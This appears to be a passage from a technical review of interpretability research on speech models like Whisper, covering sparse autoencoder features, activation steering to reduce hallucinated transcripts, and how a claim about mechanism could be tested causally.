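TopK sets all but the largest values to zero. For Whisper small, a typical autoencoder turns 768 activations into 6,144 features, of which about 50 are active in each frame. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes such an autoencoder as a set of linear probes without known labels, since each row of W_enc computes a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers have to work out what each feature responds to, so the first premise is as uncertain as for any other probe. The list of features may also be incomplete.

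In *AudioSAE*, Aparin and colleagues trained autoencoders on every encoder layer of Whisper small and HuBERT Base. More than half of the features reappeared when they repeated the training with a different random seed, but features from HuBERT and Whisper didn't match. Erasing a concept from the activations required removing 19% to 27% of the features, which the researchers see as a sign that the features separate concepts well. If those percentages refer to all 6,144 features, that is roughly 1,170 to 1,660 features, more than the number of activations in the layer. LEACE can erase a property with two values by removing a single direction. The features may still be easier to interpret, but they don't isolate such a property in a small number of features.

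Autoencoders are more informative when researchers change a feature and let the model continue. *Feature Discovery in Audio Models*, by Sadov, describes a feature in Whisper tiny that responds to the sound "th". Turning it down removed "th" from several places in a transcript. In large-v3, multiplying a feature for comma-like pauses by 100 filled the transcript with commas. These are single demonstrations on one recording, but the changes match what the features seemed to represent, which would rarely happen if the model were damaged at random. Sadov also found features for laughter, sirens and keyboard clatter but does not report changing them, so these features do not settle the claim in Whisper-AT that the transcript depends on the type of background sound.

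The largest intervention reduced the speech that Whisper invents. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers only on non-speech recordings, to separate those that Whisper treats as speech from those that it doesn't. This avoids the main problem with comparing audiobooks and noise. They picked the most predictive features, then turned down those that predicted hallucination and turned up those that predicted its absence. Without steering, Whisper small hallucinated on 72.63% of the test recordings and large-v3 on 86.88%. With steering, the figures were 14.11% and 27.33%, but both models made slightly more errors on real speech. Steering the raw activations with a difference in means worked less well.

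The steered encoder features do affect Whisper's behaviour, and general damage is an unlikely explanation because Whisper could still transcribe most real speech. But the study counts a non-speech recording as hallucinated if it would pass Whisper's filter, without checking the text itself. The filter uses Whisper's estimate of the probability that the recording contains no speech and its confidence in the text. Steering could change these two numbers enough for the filter to reject a recording while the decoder still invented words. That is good enough for a user who relies on the filter, but it isn't evidence that the decoder has stopped inventing words.

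Aparin, Popov and colleagues also argue that if a linear boundary separates the two groups, there must be a direction along which one can steer the model. This again assumes that the model uses whatever a probe can decode, which is false for any direction that doesn't affect the later layers. The assumption was more likely to hold here than for gender because the labels came from Whisper's own output. Something in the encoder must influence that output, whereas the speaker's gender may not influence a transcript.

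Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered features in CosyVoice3, a system that generates speech from text. They raised the probability of laughter from 0.02 to 0.79 and flipped the perceived gender of the speaker without changing the words. A speech synthesiser has to produce some voice, so a feature for gender is clearly useful there. The result is little evidence that a speech recogniser uses such a feature, because a recogniser can produce the same transcript for any voice.

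### Evidence for a mechanism

Even a clean intervention shows only that a direction influences the output. Barez and colleagues warn that steering can affect several features at once, work through unintended paths, and fail on data unlike that used to find the direction. They also note that Transformers often represent the same information in several places, so finding one component with a strong effect may reveal only a small part of the process.

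A claim about mechanism should therefore predict a particular change in the output. For example, the claim might be that a recogniser uses the speaker's gender to interpret vowels. Researchers could synthesise a word whose vowel would make it "bet" from a typical man and "bit" from a typical woman, and place it in sentences where either word makes sense. Shifting the activations from the male average towards the female average should change the transcription from "bet" to "bit", and the reverse shift should do the opposite. Words without an ambiguous vowel should stay the same.

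The direction should be estimated from speakers who aren't in the test, and shifts of the same size in random directions should have no consistent effect. Probes for loudness, microphone and the other speech sounds should give the same readings before and after the shift. Patching could then trace the effect through the network by restoring the original activations one component at a time and checking which restorations bring back "bet". If the transcripts didn't change, a nonlinear probe on the next few layers would show whether the network had recovered the speaker's original gender from information the shift left intact.
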